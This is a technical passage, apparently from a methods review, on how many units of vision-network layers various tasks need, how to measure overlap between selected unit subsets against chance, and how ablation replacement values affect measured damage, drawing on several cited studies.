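The median class needed 10 filters at the 50% threshold and 40 at the 90% threshold. Agrawal and colleagues summed up the 90% results by saying that most classes need around 30 to 40 filters. That fairly describes the middle of the range, but only eight of the 20 classes needed 30 to 40, and five needed 80 or 100.

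Changing the threshold also changes how the classes compare. Aeroplanes, birds and cows all needed 15 filters to reach half of full performance, but to reach 90%, cows needed two and a half times as many as aeroplanes. Bicycles needed far fewer filters than aeroplanes at 50% and almost as many at 90%. One or two very good filters can greatly improve performance on a class without helping much with its harder images. When the researchers tested filters one at a time, they found some resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, all of which needed few filters to reach 50%.

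The low count for people may be partly due to how PASCAL results are scored. The standard measure, average precision, reflects how well a classifier ranks images of the class above all others, and a random ranking scores roughly the class's share of the images. People are the most common class in PASCAL, so their curve starts well above zero. As with cats and dogs, measuring from chance instead of zero would probably raise the number of filters needed for 50%.

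Training the network further on PASCAL lowered the median count at 90% only from 40 to 35, although the count for cows fell from 100 to 50. None of these counts are for the final layer, fc-7, whose results Agrawal and colleagues put in the supplementary material. They found that filters became more selective for particular classes from the first layer to the seventh, so counts at conv-5 are a poor guide to counts at fc-7.

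### What random sets achieve

Neither of these tables includes randomly chosen sets of the same size. This is a serious gap, because random sets can do very well. In *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles*, Ruben and Pehlevan (2023) trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten dog breeds using the 2,048 final-layer features of ResNeXt, a convolutional network. They found the features so redundant that a fraction of them was enough for accurate classification.

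Suppose forward selection had returned 205 of the 2,048 final-layer units of ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and a readout from them reached 90% of the full layer's accuracy. A tenth of the layer would be doing most of the work, which sounds like a discovery about those 205 units. But Nanda and colleagues found that random sets of about that size reach 90% on average as well. The size of a selected set is informative only in comparison with random sets, for example through the gain at the same size:

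gain(*k*) = *A*(selected set of *k*) − average *A*(random sets of *k*).

The comparison is fair only if the random sets come from the same layer and their readouts use the same training images and the same penalty on large weights. Measuring how much the random sets vary requires several of them. The selected set also needs a score on images the search never used, since otherwise part of the gain is selection bias.

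Thresholds based on accuracy can also hide a large increase in errors when accuracy is near its ceiling. If the full layer were 99% accurate and a smaller set of units 98%, the smaller set would keep 99% of full performance and pass any usual test of sufficiency, yet it would make twice as many mistakes. In such cases, the change in errors is worth reporting too.

Nanda and colleagues built a measure of redundancy from random sets. For a task and a threshold τ, they look for the smallest size *f* at which random sets reach, on average, a share τ of the full layer's performance. They define

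diffused redundancy = 1 − *f* / (number of units in the layer),

which is the share of units that one can throw away at random. They trained a new linear readout for each set. The table turns their results for τ = 0.9 back into numbers of units. The numbers are approximate, because they tried only a few sizes and five random sets of each.

| Network | Units in final layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
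|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

For CIFAR-10, the number of units needed varies only by a factor of two across networks, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. Percentages make the networks look more different than they are, because 30% of the units in the small transformer is 115 units, while 5% in VGG-16 is 205. Reports of set size should therefore give both the count and the percentage.

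The number of units needed depends heavily on the task. The two tasks with about 100 classes need more units in every network, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the number of classes is the reason. It can't be the only reason, because the task with 37 kinds of pet needs no more units than CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. All of these networks trained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, and that probably helps with the pet task. Training also matters. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 have equally wide final layers, but ResNet-50 needs 1,638 random units for flowers, while WideResNet-50-2 needs 1,024. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors) could lose even more units.

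Nanda and colleagues also compared random units with the principal components that capture the most variance. In ResNet-50, a readout from random units did worse than one from the same number of top components when the sets were smaller than about 20% of the layer. Above that, the two were nearly equal. If this holds for other networks, selection can help most with small sets, on the steep part of the curve, because larger random sets already capture about as much of the variation between images as any set of that size could.

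This redundancy seems to require a wide layer. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower final layers, random sets had to include a larger share of the units, reaching about 90% in a version with eight units. The strength of dropout made almost no difference, although dropout might be expected to increase redundancy because it switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without them.

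### How the readout and the number of images change the answer

With plenty of training images, extra units seldom do a linear readout much harm. With very few images, most units can be harmful. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy*, gave a readout one training image for each of five types of aircraft and the 2,048 final-layer features of a ResNet-50. They ranked the units by an importance score, which for two classes is

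importance = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂| / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂),

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the unit's mean activations for the two classes and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are measures of its spread within them. For more than two classes, they averaged the score over all pairs. As they removed the least important units, the error went down until about 110 units were left. About 1% of the units, or roughly 20, did as well as the full layer. When they trained the whole network on the five images instead of only a readout, the best number was about 255.

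An artificial example with two units illustrates the effect. Unit 1 averages −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Unit 2 averages −10 and +10, with a standard deviation of 10. Unit 1 separates the classes better, with an importance of 1.67 against 1 for unit 2, but unit 2 has much larger activations. Zhang and colleagues simulated the task with a linear readout and with one that assigned each image to the class with the nearest average.

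| Readout | Training images per class | Unit 1 alone | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| Linear | 500 | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Nearest average | 500 | 95.2% | 84.4% |

With one image per class, the two readouts are the same. Both put the boundary halfway between the two training images, and the distance between those images depends mostly on unit 2, which is noisy. With 500 images, the linear readout learns how noisy unit 2 is and gives it a small weight, so adding unit 2 helps. The nearest-average readout then has precise averages, but more data can't stop it from treating a difference of 10 on unit 2 as ten times as important as a difference of 1 on unit 1.

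In real networks, the benefit of removing units disappeared for linear readouts once there were dozens of images per class. For the nearest-average readout, it shrank at first and then stayed about the same, even with hundreds of images per class. Like that readout, the separation index in the cats-and-dogs search depends on plain distances, which may be why 34 maps had a clearly higher index than all 768 but improved classification accuracy only slightly.

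Zhang and colleagues computed the importance scores from the statistics of the whole data set, which someone with only five training images would not have. When they estimated the scores from the training images alone, they could no longer tell which units to remove. Their result therefore shows that a good set of 110 units exists, but not that a search could find it with so little data. Their practical method keeps all the units and gives less weight to those that seem unimportant.

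The number of training images can also cause performance to drop as units are added. Ruben and Pehlevan analyzed a least-squares readout without a penalty on large weights and showed that its error peaks when the number of units equals the number of training images, because the readout then has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including the noise. With 100 training images, performance could rise over the first few dozen units, collapse near 100 and recover later. Depending on the threshold, performance might first reach it before the collapse or only afterward, giving very different set sizes. Tuning the penalty at each set size largely removes the problem.

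### Recent vision encoders

Some of the smallest sets in recent work come from medical imaging. In *Post-training Feature Pruning for Fundus Images Classification*, Pham and colleagues (2026) removed final-layer features from networks that diagnose diseases from photographs of the back of the eye. They reported removing up to 96% of the features while improving both AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

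Greedy feature pruning divides the features into groups, scores each group alone, and then builds up a set by evaluating each group once more. It differs from forward selection as used here because it never rescores all the remaining groups after an addition. The criterion is performance on the training images, which can favour features that help to fit those particular images. The experimenter also sets a minimum share of features to keep.

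| Network | All features | DDR (diabetic eye disease) | Messidor-2 (diabetic eye disease) | PAPILA (glaucoma) | ODIR (several diseases) | RETINA (several diseases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 768 | 256 | 416 | 32 | 736 | 56 |
| CoAtNet | 1,024 | 103 | 32 | 30 | 656 | 410 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 2,152 | 2,104 | 1,824 | 1,292 | 2,005 | 2,061 |

These numbers are hard to interpret as properties of the tasks. DDR and Messidor-2 involve the same task on different photographs, yet selection kept more features for Messidor-2 with ViT and more for DDR with CoAtNet. Some of the feature counts are very close to round percentages of the layer size: 103 is about 10% of 1,024, 410 is about 40% of 1,024, and 1,292 is about 60% of 2,152. This suggests that the minimum share, rather than the performance curve, sometimes determined the count.

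The evidence for the smallest sets is also weak. With 30 features, CoAtNet's accuracy on PAPILA rose from 79.7% to 85.1%, while with 32 features ViT's fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 74 images, so these changes amount to four more correct answers for CoAtNet and three fewer for ViT. The supplement compares the method with other pruning methods but not with random groups of features.

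In one case, the result depended heavily on the performance measure. On Messidor-2, EfficientNetV2 kept 85% of its features, but the share of diseased eyes it detected fell from 81% to 19%. AUROC can hide this failure because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. If all the scores drop together, the ranking stays the same, but far fewer images pass the fixed cut-off for a diagnosis. A set of features that is sufficient for ranking patients may therefore need a new cut-off before it is useful for deciding which of them to refer.

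Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, studied CLIP and its relatives SigLIP and SigLIP2, which learn to match images with captions. These networks can classify an image without a trained readout by comparing its features with those of a written description of each class. The researchers removed the directions in which the features vary least. As a baseline, they removed equally many directions at random, and repeated this 500 times. They measured top-five accuracy on ImageNet, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. In a large CLIP model with 768 dimensions, removing the 164 low-variance directions lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 91.1%, while random removal lowered it to 89.3%. In a large SigLIP2 model, removing 405 of 1,024 directions lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 88.4%, while random removal lowered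 it to 83.9%.

In SigLIP2, the choice of directions accounts for the 4.5-point difference from random removal. But each direction is a weighted combination of many units, so the result doesn't mean that 405 units could be removed. The same caution applies to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* tested its smallest version on a task with 200 classes. A readout from 199 principal components was more accurate (79.8%) than one from all 384 units (78.3%), but computing those components still requires all 384 units.

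Even random combinations of features can be enough. *Raptor* (2025) compresses features from a large DINOv2 model into random weighted sums, which it uses to classify three-dimensional medical scans. Performance levelled off at about 100 sums and barely differed between random draws. However, for the ResNet-50 that Nanda and colleagues tested, random units did clearly better than the same number of random sums.

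Some newer networks use *Matryoshka* training, in which the first 64 features, the first 128 and so on must each work on their own, so users can drop the rest. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) describes a model trained this way, which produces 2,048 features for images, video and text. The first 256 kept 98.7% of full performance on both image and video tasks. Shortening the list hurt classification least and retrieval most, especially at 64 and 128 features. Retrieval has to pick out one item among many similar ones, so it probably needs finer detail than sorting images into classes.

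Matryoshka training does not fully explain how much the first 256 features can do. Nanda and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way and found that its first few features did better than random units from ordinary networks, but the advantage soon disappeared as the sets grew. Random units from the Matryoshka network also did well, although the training aimed to concentrate information in its first features.

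## Measuring the overlap between task subsets

If two tasks each need 50 units, they may need the same 50 or entirely different ones. The obvious way to measure the overlap is to run forward selection once for each task and count the units the two subsets share. Deciding whether that count is high or low is harder, because random sets also share units, and two searches for the same task can return quite different sets.

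### Counting shared units

Suppose a layer has *n* units and the two task subsets contain *a* and *b* of them. Let *r* be the number of units in both. The Jaccard index divides *r* by the number of units in either set:

*J* = *r* / (*a* + *b* − *r*).

The Jaccard index, *J*, is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Some researchers instead use the Dice index, *D* = 2*r* / (*a* + *b*), which divides the shared count by the average size of the sets. The two are related by *J* = *D* / (2 − *D*).

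Neither index allows for chance. Two random sets share *ab*/*n* units on average, which for two sets of 50 from 2,048 units is 1.2. Ludmila Kuncheva proposed an index that subtracts this amount. For two sets of the same size *k*, it is

*K* = (*r* − *k*²/*n*) / (*k* − *k*²/*n*).

Kuncheva's index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. If the two sets of 50 share 10 units, the Jaccard index is 10/90 = 0.11 and Kuncheva's index is 8.78/48.78 = 0.18. Two sets of 410 units that share 82 also have a Jaccard index of 0.11, but their Kuncheva's index is 0 because random sets of that size share 82 units on average. Jaccard values from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

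Unequal subset sizes also limit how high the Jaccard index can go. In the face network, 16 units were enough for good identification, while viewpoint required nearly half of the 512. If one set had 16 units and the other 250, the index could not exceed 16/250 = 0.064, even if the larger set contained all 16 units. Two solutions are to select the same number of units for both tasks, or to report the share of the smaller set that lies in the larger one along with the share expected by chance, which here is 250/512, or 49%.

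### Testing against chance

The hypergeometric test gives the probability that random sets would share at least as many units as the real ones. For two sets of size *k*, the probability of sharing exactly *x* units is

P(*x*) = C(*k*, *x*) × C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *x*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *n*. The test adds up these probabilities from *r* to *k*. For two sets of 50 from 2,048 units, the probability of sharing ten or more is about 1 in 7 million. The probability of sharing four or more is 3.2%, so an overlap of four is already significant at the usual 5% level, although 46 of the 50 units in each set are different. A significant result shows only that the overlap is greater than chance, which is compatible with a very small overlap.

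The hypergeometric test assumes that the search was equally likely to choose any unit. In real layers, some units hardly ever respond, and others are useful for almost every task. If 1,000 of the 2,048 units never responded to the images, two unrelated sets of 50 would share 2.4 units on average instead of 1.2. They would share four or more 21% of the time, but the test would still give a probability of 3.2%.

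A permutation test gets its chance level from the data instead. The experimenter shuffles the labels of one task among the images, which removes any real relation between image and label, and runs the selection again. The resulting set reflects only the habits of the search, such as never choosing silent units. After many shuffles, the *p*-value is

(1 + number of shuffled sets that share at least *r* units with the other task's set) / (1 + number of shuffles).

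With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Each shuffle needs a complete search, so the test is practical only with a fast selection method. A faster version reuses the selected sets and replaces each unit in one of them with a random unit that has similar activity.

### Comparing tasks with repeated runs

These tests show whether two tasks share more units than unrelated tasks would. To claim that the two tasks use different units, one also has to show that they share fewer units than separate runs on the same task do.

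In the earlier example of 50 groups of ten interchangeable units, two runs of forward selection on the same task shared 5 of their 50 units on average. Two random sets of 50 from those 500 units would also share 5 on average, so Kuncheva's index between the two runs would average 0. We therefore couldn't tell from an index of 0 between two different tasks whether they need the same information.

The experimenter can run the selection several times for each task, with different images each time, and compute the average overlap between runs on the same task (*W*) and between runs on different tasks (*B*). If *B* is about as large as *W*, there is no evidence that the tasks use different units. A permutation test can compare the two. With five runs per task, the experimenter pools the ten sets of selected units, divides them at random into two groups of five, and recomputes *W* − *B* as if the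 groups were the tasks. There are 126 ways to divide them, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 1/126, or 0.8%. With ten runs per task, there are 92,378 ways, so the minimum *p*-value is much lower.

For a fair comparison, runs on the same task shouldn't share more images than runs on different tasks. In fivefold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their images, which raises *W*. The cleanest design uses one collection of images with labels for both tasks, since otherwise a difference between the unit subsets may come from the images instead of the tasks.

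### Nineteen tasks on one network

Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Head2Toe*. Their 19 tasks, each with 1,000 training images, included naming flowers and pets, detecting disease in medical images, and estimating the position of simple shapes. They took features from layers throughout a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, rather than from the final layer alone. They averaged each channel over patches of the image, so one channel could supply several features.

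For each task, they trained a linear readout with a group lasso penalty, ranked the features by the size of their weights, and trained a new readout on the highest-ranked ones. This method is not forward selection. The new readouts performed the tasks well, with an average accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 57.0% for a readout from the final layer alone and 64.3% for one that used features from all layers with the same penalty but no selection.

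They selected 2,048 of 29,800 features for each task and repeated this with three random seeds. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 20% of their features. Overlap was highest, around 40%, among tasks from the artificial image collections dSprites and sNORB. Random sets of this size would share about 7%. The Kuncheva index, which corrects for chance, is 0.14 for an overlap of 20% and 0.36 for 40%.

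The true chance level was probably higher than 7%. Evci and colleagues found that the features selected for most tasks came mainly from later layers, while the tasks least like ImageNet also drew on early ones. If the features for two tasks were chosen at random from the same half of the network's features, they would overlap by about 14%. Some of the measured overlap may therefore reflect only that the tasks use similar layers. Conversely, two tasks that rely on different layers will share few features even if those layers contain much the same information. The runs for each task also appear to have differed only in their random seed. Repeating the selection with new images would probably change the sets more, so agreement between seeds probably overstates how stable the selection is.

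Agrawal and colleagues had made a similar comparison within one layer. For each pair of their 20 object classes, they compared the 50 highest-ranked of 256 filters. Chance overlap is 50/256, or about 20%. They found little overlap in general, but related classes were more likely to share filters.

### Units chosen to match human judgments

A group at the University of Trento studied a different kind of task, predicting how similar people find two images. They used six collections of 120 photographs each, showing animals, vehicles, fruit, vegetables, furniture and a mixture. People rated the similarity of every pair within a collection from 0 to 10, which gives 7,140 ratings per collection.

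Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, computed the similarity of the same pairs from the 4,096 units in the penultimate layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their score was *R*², the squared correlation between the network's similarities and people's ratings. They chose units in two stages:

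1. Remove each unit by itself, recompute *R*², put the unit back, and rank the units by how much *R*² fell.
2. Add the units to an empty set in that order, compute *R*² after each addition, and keep the set with the highest value.

This method ranks units rather than searching stepwise, but the researchers also tried true forward selection. To save time, they first dropped units that were silent or nearly identical to another unit, and stopped the search when *R*² reached its maximum on the training images. In each of five rotating splits, they chose units using 96 images and tested them on the other 24. The table gives average *R*² on the test images and the average number of units.

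| Collection | *R*² with all 4,096 units | *R*² with ranking | Units | *R*² with forward selection | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.60 | 0.75 | 806 | 0.73 | 464 |
| Vehicles | 0.50 | 0.55 | 654 | 0.53 | 615 |
| Fruit | 0.27 | 0.39 | 572 | 0.36 | 516 |
| Furniture | 0.31 | 0.37 | 582 | 0.37 | 478 |
| Vegetables | 0.34 | 0.41 | 559 | 0.37 | 590 |
| Mixture | 0.45 | 0.56 | 831 | 0.51 | 517 |

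Removing most of the units improved the predictions in every collection. The method's lack of a trained readout helps explain this. Every unit counts in proportion to its activity, so the only way to reduce the influence of an irrelevant unit is to remove it. Tarigopula and colleagues also tried learning a weight for each unit by ridge regression. This predicted the test ratings less well than selection in all six collections, probably because 96 images are too few to learn 4,096 weights reliably.

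Forward selection was never better than the simpler ranking on the test images, probably because it compares many more sets of units and so is more prone to selection bias. For animals, though, it came within 0.02 of the ranking's *R*² with just over half as many units. The number of units that seem necessary to predict people's judgments therefore depends heavily on the search method.

Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, asked whether the sets of units differ between collections. They applied the ranking method to all 120 images at once, relying on earlier evidence that it generalises, and obtained sets of 543 to 928 units. The overlap between sets, measured by the Dice index, ranged from 0.13 for vehicles and fruit to 0.28 for fruit and vegetables.

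Bavaresco and colleagues put the chance level between 0.04 and 0.1 and concluded that every pair of sets was more alike than chance. That range is too low, because the expected Dice index for two random sets of *a* and *b* units out of *n* is 2*ab* / (*n*(*a* + *b*)), which is between 0.14 and 0.22 for the reported set sizes. The table compares several pairs with chance. Its last column gives the correlation between the main directions of the two sets, which is relevant later.

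| Pair | Units | Dice index | Expected by chance | Correlation of main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetables | 626, 543 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Animals and fruit | 869, 626 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Animals and vehicles | 869, 743 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Vehicles and furniture | 743, 703 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Animals and vegetables | 869, 543 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Animals and furniture | 869, 703 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
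| Vehicles and fruit | 743, 626 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Among pairs that don't include the mixture, only fruit and vegetables overlap clearly more than expected by chance, by about ten standard deviations. Animals and furniture overlap less than expected by chance, by about three standard deviations, as if units useful for comparing animals tended to be useless for comparing furniture.

The same correction applies to the overlap across all five sets that the researchers compared. Only one of the 4,096 units appeared in all five, and about 1,500 appeared in none. Five independent random sets of these sizes would put about one unit in all five and leave about 1,600 unselected. The unselected units therefore need not be irrelevant to human similarity, although the researchers took the result as a sign that many were. They also took it as evidence against a common core of units, and they are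 probably right that there is none.

A second experiment comes close to comparing repeated runs. The researchers divided each collection's ratings into pairs that people found similar and pairs they found dissimilar, split each half at random into two parts, and selected units separately for each of the four parts. They repeated the random splits 100 times. The table gives the average Dice indices.

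| Collection | Two parts of the similar pairs | Two parts of the dissimilar pairs | One part of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Vehicles | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Fruit | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Vegetables | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Mixture | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

When the researchers compared different collections in the same way, the index was only 0.11 to 0.19. Repeated selection for one kind of judgment usually gave 0.48 or more, so unstable selection can't explain all of the difference between collections. This comparison is much better evidence of category-specific units than the low overlap alone. The exception is dissimilar pairs of vehicles, for which two runs on the same kind of judgment agreed less than runs on different kinds.

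The comparison still favours agreement within a collection, because all four parts use the same 120 images, though in different pairs. Some units may have been useful for those particular photographs and not for animals or fruit in general. Selecting units from two separate halves of the animal photographs would be a stricter test. The significance tests also treated the 100 random splits as independent, but all reuse the same ratings, so the very small *p*-values exaggerate the evidence.

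Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, compared scores instead of sets, so they didn't have to choose a set size. They scored the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of two versions of VGG-16, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Ecoset, another large photograph dataset. A channel's score was how much the match with human ratings fell when they removed that channel. Using only the highest-scoring channels improved predictions of held-out ratings in all 12 combinations of network and image collection, though fewer than half of the channels were enough in only five. They held out ratings rather than images, so a test image could also have appeared in training.

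The scores for fruit and vegetables had a correlation of 0.67 in the ImageNet network and 0.48 in the Ecoset one. Most other correlations between collections were between −0.2 and 0.2. A correlation uses the whole ranking, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff for the set, but it does depend on how reliable the scores are. If two runs on the same collection had a correlation of only 0.3, a correlation of 0.2 between collections would be close to the maximum one could expect.

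### Different units with the same information

If units 1 and 2 are exact copies and the search picks unit 1 for one task and unit 2 for the other, the Jaccard index is 0, even though the two readouts receive the same numbers. Repeating the search would show that the choice is arbitrary, but not whether the tasks use the same information.

Tarigopula and colleagues found a possible case of this. For each image collection, they ran five rounds of cross-validation, each of which selected a set of units. They then passed 50,000 ImageNet images through the network with only one set active at a time, and compared the probabilities that the network's original classifier gave to the 1,000 classes. For animals, the probabilities from two sets had an average correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. For vegetables, where the number of selected units varied most between rounds, it was 0.68 to 0.93. The sets carried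 much of the same information about object classes. However, overlap between the training images probably contributed to the agreement, and random sets of several hundred units might have agreed nearly as well.

A more direct remedy is to test each set on the other task. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sets for tasks 1 and 2, and let *A*₂(*S*) be the accuracy of a new readout trained for task 2 on a set *S*. The difference *A*₂(*S*₂) − *A*₂(*S*₁) is the cost of using the other task's units. Random sets of the same size give it a scale:

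share of the advantage lost = [*A*₂(*S*₂) − *A*₂(*S*₁)] / [*A*₂(*S*₂) − *A*₂(random)].

If task 2's own units give 90% accuracy, task 1's units 84% and random units 82%, then switching to task 1's units loses 6 of the 8 points by which task 2's own units beat random ones, a ratio of 0.75. A ratio near 0 means that task 1's units serve task 2 as well as its own do, however few units the sets share, while a ratio near 1 means that task 1's units do no better than random ones. All three accuracies should come from images that neither search used. When a task's own units barely beat random ones, the ratio becomes unstable and the differences in accuracy are more informative.

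This test would give the right answer in the layer with 50 groups of interchangeable units. If two tasks both needed one unit from every group, each task's set would work perfectly for the other task, even though the two sets shared no more units than random sets would.

Evci and colleagues ran such a test on all 19 of their tasks by training a readout for each task on features selected for another, then comparing its accuracy with that of the task's own features. For most tasks, the borrowed features were worse, and no task's features were best for all the others. This supports the idea that the low overlap reflects real differences between the tasks, though it is hard to tell how specific the features are without random sets for comparison. The flower and pet tasks, however, did better with features selected for some other tasks, including estimating the camera's elevation in pictures of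 toys. Both tasks are close to ImageNet, and many sets of features may work well for them. Their own selection may also have been noisy, because it used only 1,000 training images.

### Comparing directions instead of units

Two tasks can also use the same units and still depend on different information. Suppose units 3 and 4 are independent and have equal variance, and one task depends on their sum and the other on their difference. Both tasks need both units, so the Jaccard index is 1, but the sum and the difference are uncorrelated.

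A linear readout for a yes-or-no task has one weight per unit, and these weights define a direction in the space of activations. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (*w*₁ · *w*₂) / (|*w*₁| |*w*₂|).

The cosine between two readout directions is 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 0 for the sum and the difference, as it should be. But it is also 0 for the two copies, because one readout puts all its weight on unit 1 and the other on unit 2. A better measure is the correlation between the two readouts' outputs over many images.

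| Example | Jaccard index | Cosine of the weights | Correlation of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task uses one of two copies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks use the sum and difference of two units | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small cosines should also be compared with the level expected by chance. In a layer of 512 units, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, so nearly all such pairs are close to perpendicular. Correlations between outputs can result from correlations between the labels. If most of the men in a set of photographs had beards, readouts for gender and for beards would agree even if they used different information. Measuring the correlation on images in which the two labels are independent avoids this problem.

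Bavaresco and colleagues used a related method to compare their sets of units. They computed each set's activations for 50,000 ImageNet images and found the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. For each pair of sets, they then correlated the images' positions along the two components. The last column of the table of pairs above gives the results. The animal and vegetable sets share exactly as many units as random sets would, but the images' positions along their first components have a correlation of 0.63, a similarity that counting shared units would miss.

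They interpreted the negative correlations for furniture as a sign that its units represent something different, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a correlation of −0.62 indicates as strong a relationship as one of 0.62. The furniture units responded most to man-made objects with straight lines and least to animals and vegetation. The animal units responded most to animals, especially birds, and least to man-made things. The main direction in both sets may therefore run between natural and man-made things, with opposite signs.

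A low correlation is more informative here than a low overlap. Two random sets of several hundred units from a redundant layer would probably have nearly the same main direction, so the correlation of 0.14 between vehicles and fruit suggests that selection picked out different information. When the researchers clustered the 50,000 images by each set's activations, the fruit and vegetable sets produced very similar clusters, while the furniture clusters agreed with those of the other sets no better than chance. Since clustering uses the whole arrangement of images, not only one direction, this result supports their claim that the furniture units are different, despite the misreading of the sign.

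The face network is the clearest example of how analyzing units and analyzing directions can lead to different conclusions. *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), a later account of that research, notes that readings from single units and from whole populations can diverge and are hard to reconcile in living brains. In a network, an experimenter can record every unit and compare the two kinds of reading directly.

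In the 2020 study, Parde and colleagues computed the 512 principal components of the final-layer features and ordered them by how much variance they explained. They then tested each task on a sliding window of 30 components, starting with 1 to 30, then 2 to 31, and so on. Identification worked best with the first components. Information about gender was strongest around components 2 to 10 and again around 164 to 202, and information about viewpoint was strongest around 220 to 230.

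The readout directions for individual people lay mostly within the first 150 components. The gender direction was concentrated between about 150 and 200, and the viewpoint direction beyond 200. A random direction would be spread evenly over all 512 components, so the tendency of random directions in a large space to be nearly perpendicular doesn't alone explain this separation.

The units showed no such separation. The researchers measured how closely each unit's axis aligned with the components tied to identity, gender and viewpoint, and the three distributions overlapped almost completely. If units were selected for identity and for viewpoint, the overlap between the two sets would therefore depend mainly on their sizes. Depending on the index, the tasks could appear to share many units or almost none, even though they use largely separate directions.

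This arrangement may also explain why viewpoint needed so many units. The viewpoint direction lies among components that explain little variance, so in any small set of units the much larger variation due to identity would obscure it. With enough units, a readout can cancel that variation and recover the viewpoint.

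## How ablation tests whether units are necessary

Ablation reverses forward selection by starting with the whole layer and removing units. Barrett and colleagues note that silencing a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult. In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence any set of units, restore it, and test thousands of other sets on the same images.

### The procedure

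1. Choose the units to remove, for example the task subset that forward selection returned, without using the test images.
2. Choose a replacement value for each of these units and compute it from the training images.
3. Run the test images through the network with the replacement values in place. In a convolutional layer the value fills the unit's whole map, and in a vision transformer it goes into the same coordinate of every token.
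4. Score every task of interest, using either the old readout or a new one trained on the remaining units.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with control sets and compare the results.

Step 2 is necessary because the next layer needs a number from every unit. The experimenter can't leave the unit out, so they give it a value that doesn't depend on the image.

### Choosing the replacement value

The usual replacements for a unit's activation are zero, its mean over a set of reference images, and its value on another random image. Their effects are easiest to compare in the final layer, with a fixed linear readout. Suppose least squares gave a unit the weight *w*, and the unit's activation *h* has mean μ and variance σ². Replacing *h* with *v* changes the readout's output by *w*(*v* − *h*). The readout's existing errors are uncorrelated with the unit, so its mean squared error rises by the average square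 of this change.

| Replacement | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | *w*²(σ² + μ²) |
| Mean | *w*²σ² |
| Value from another image | 2*w*²σ² |

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean removes the unit's variation, and the resulting mean squared change in the readout's output is *w*²σ², where *w* is the unit's readout weight and σ² is the variance of its activation. Replacing the activation with zero adds *w*²μ², where μ is the mean activation, because it also shifts every output by the same amount. Changing the readout's offset would correct that shift. Replacing the activation with the unit's value from another image doubles the mean squared change to 2*w*²σ², because the readout then receives information about the wrong image.

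Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the damage from losing information *deletion* and the damage from misleading information in the replacement *spoofing*. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replaced each component's activation with the constant that did the least average damage, a method they call optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of those constants does less damage than the best one.

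For the linear readout above, the best constant is the mean. Deeper in a network there is no formula for it, so Li and Janson searched for it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which the model had to name the person who received something. They ablated attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's information separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as a random swap and 11% as much as zeroing. Most of the damage under the usual methods was therefore spoofing. One weakness of optimal ablation is that the constant can fall outside the component's normal range.

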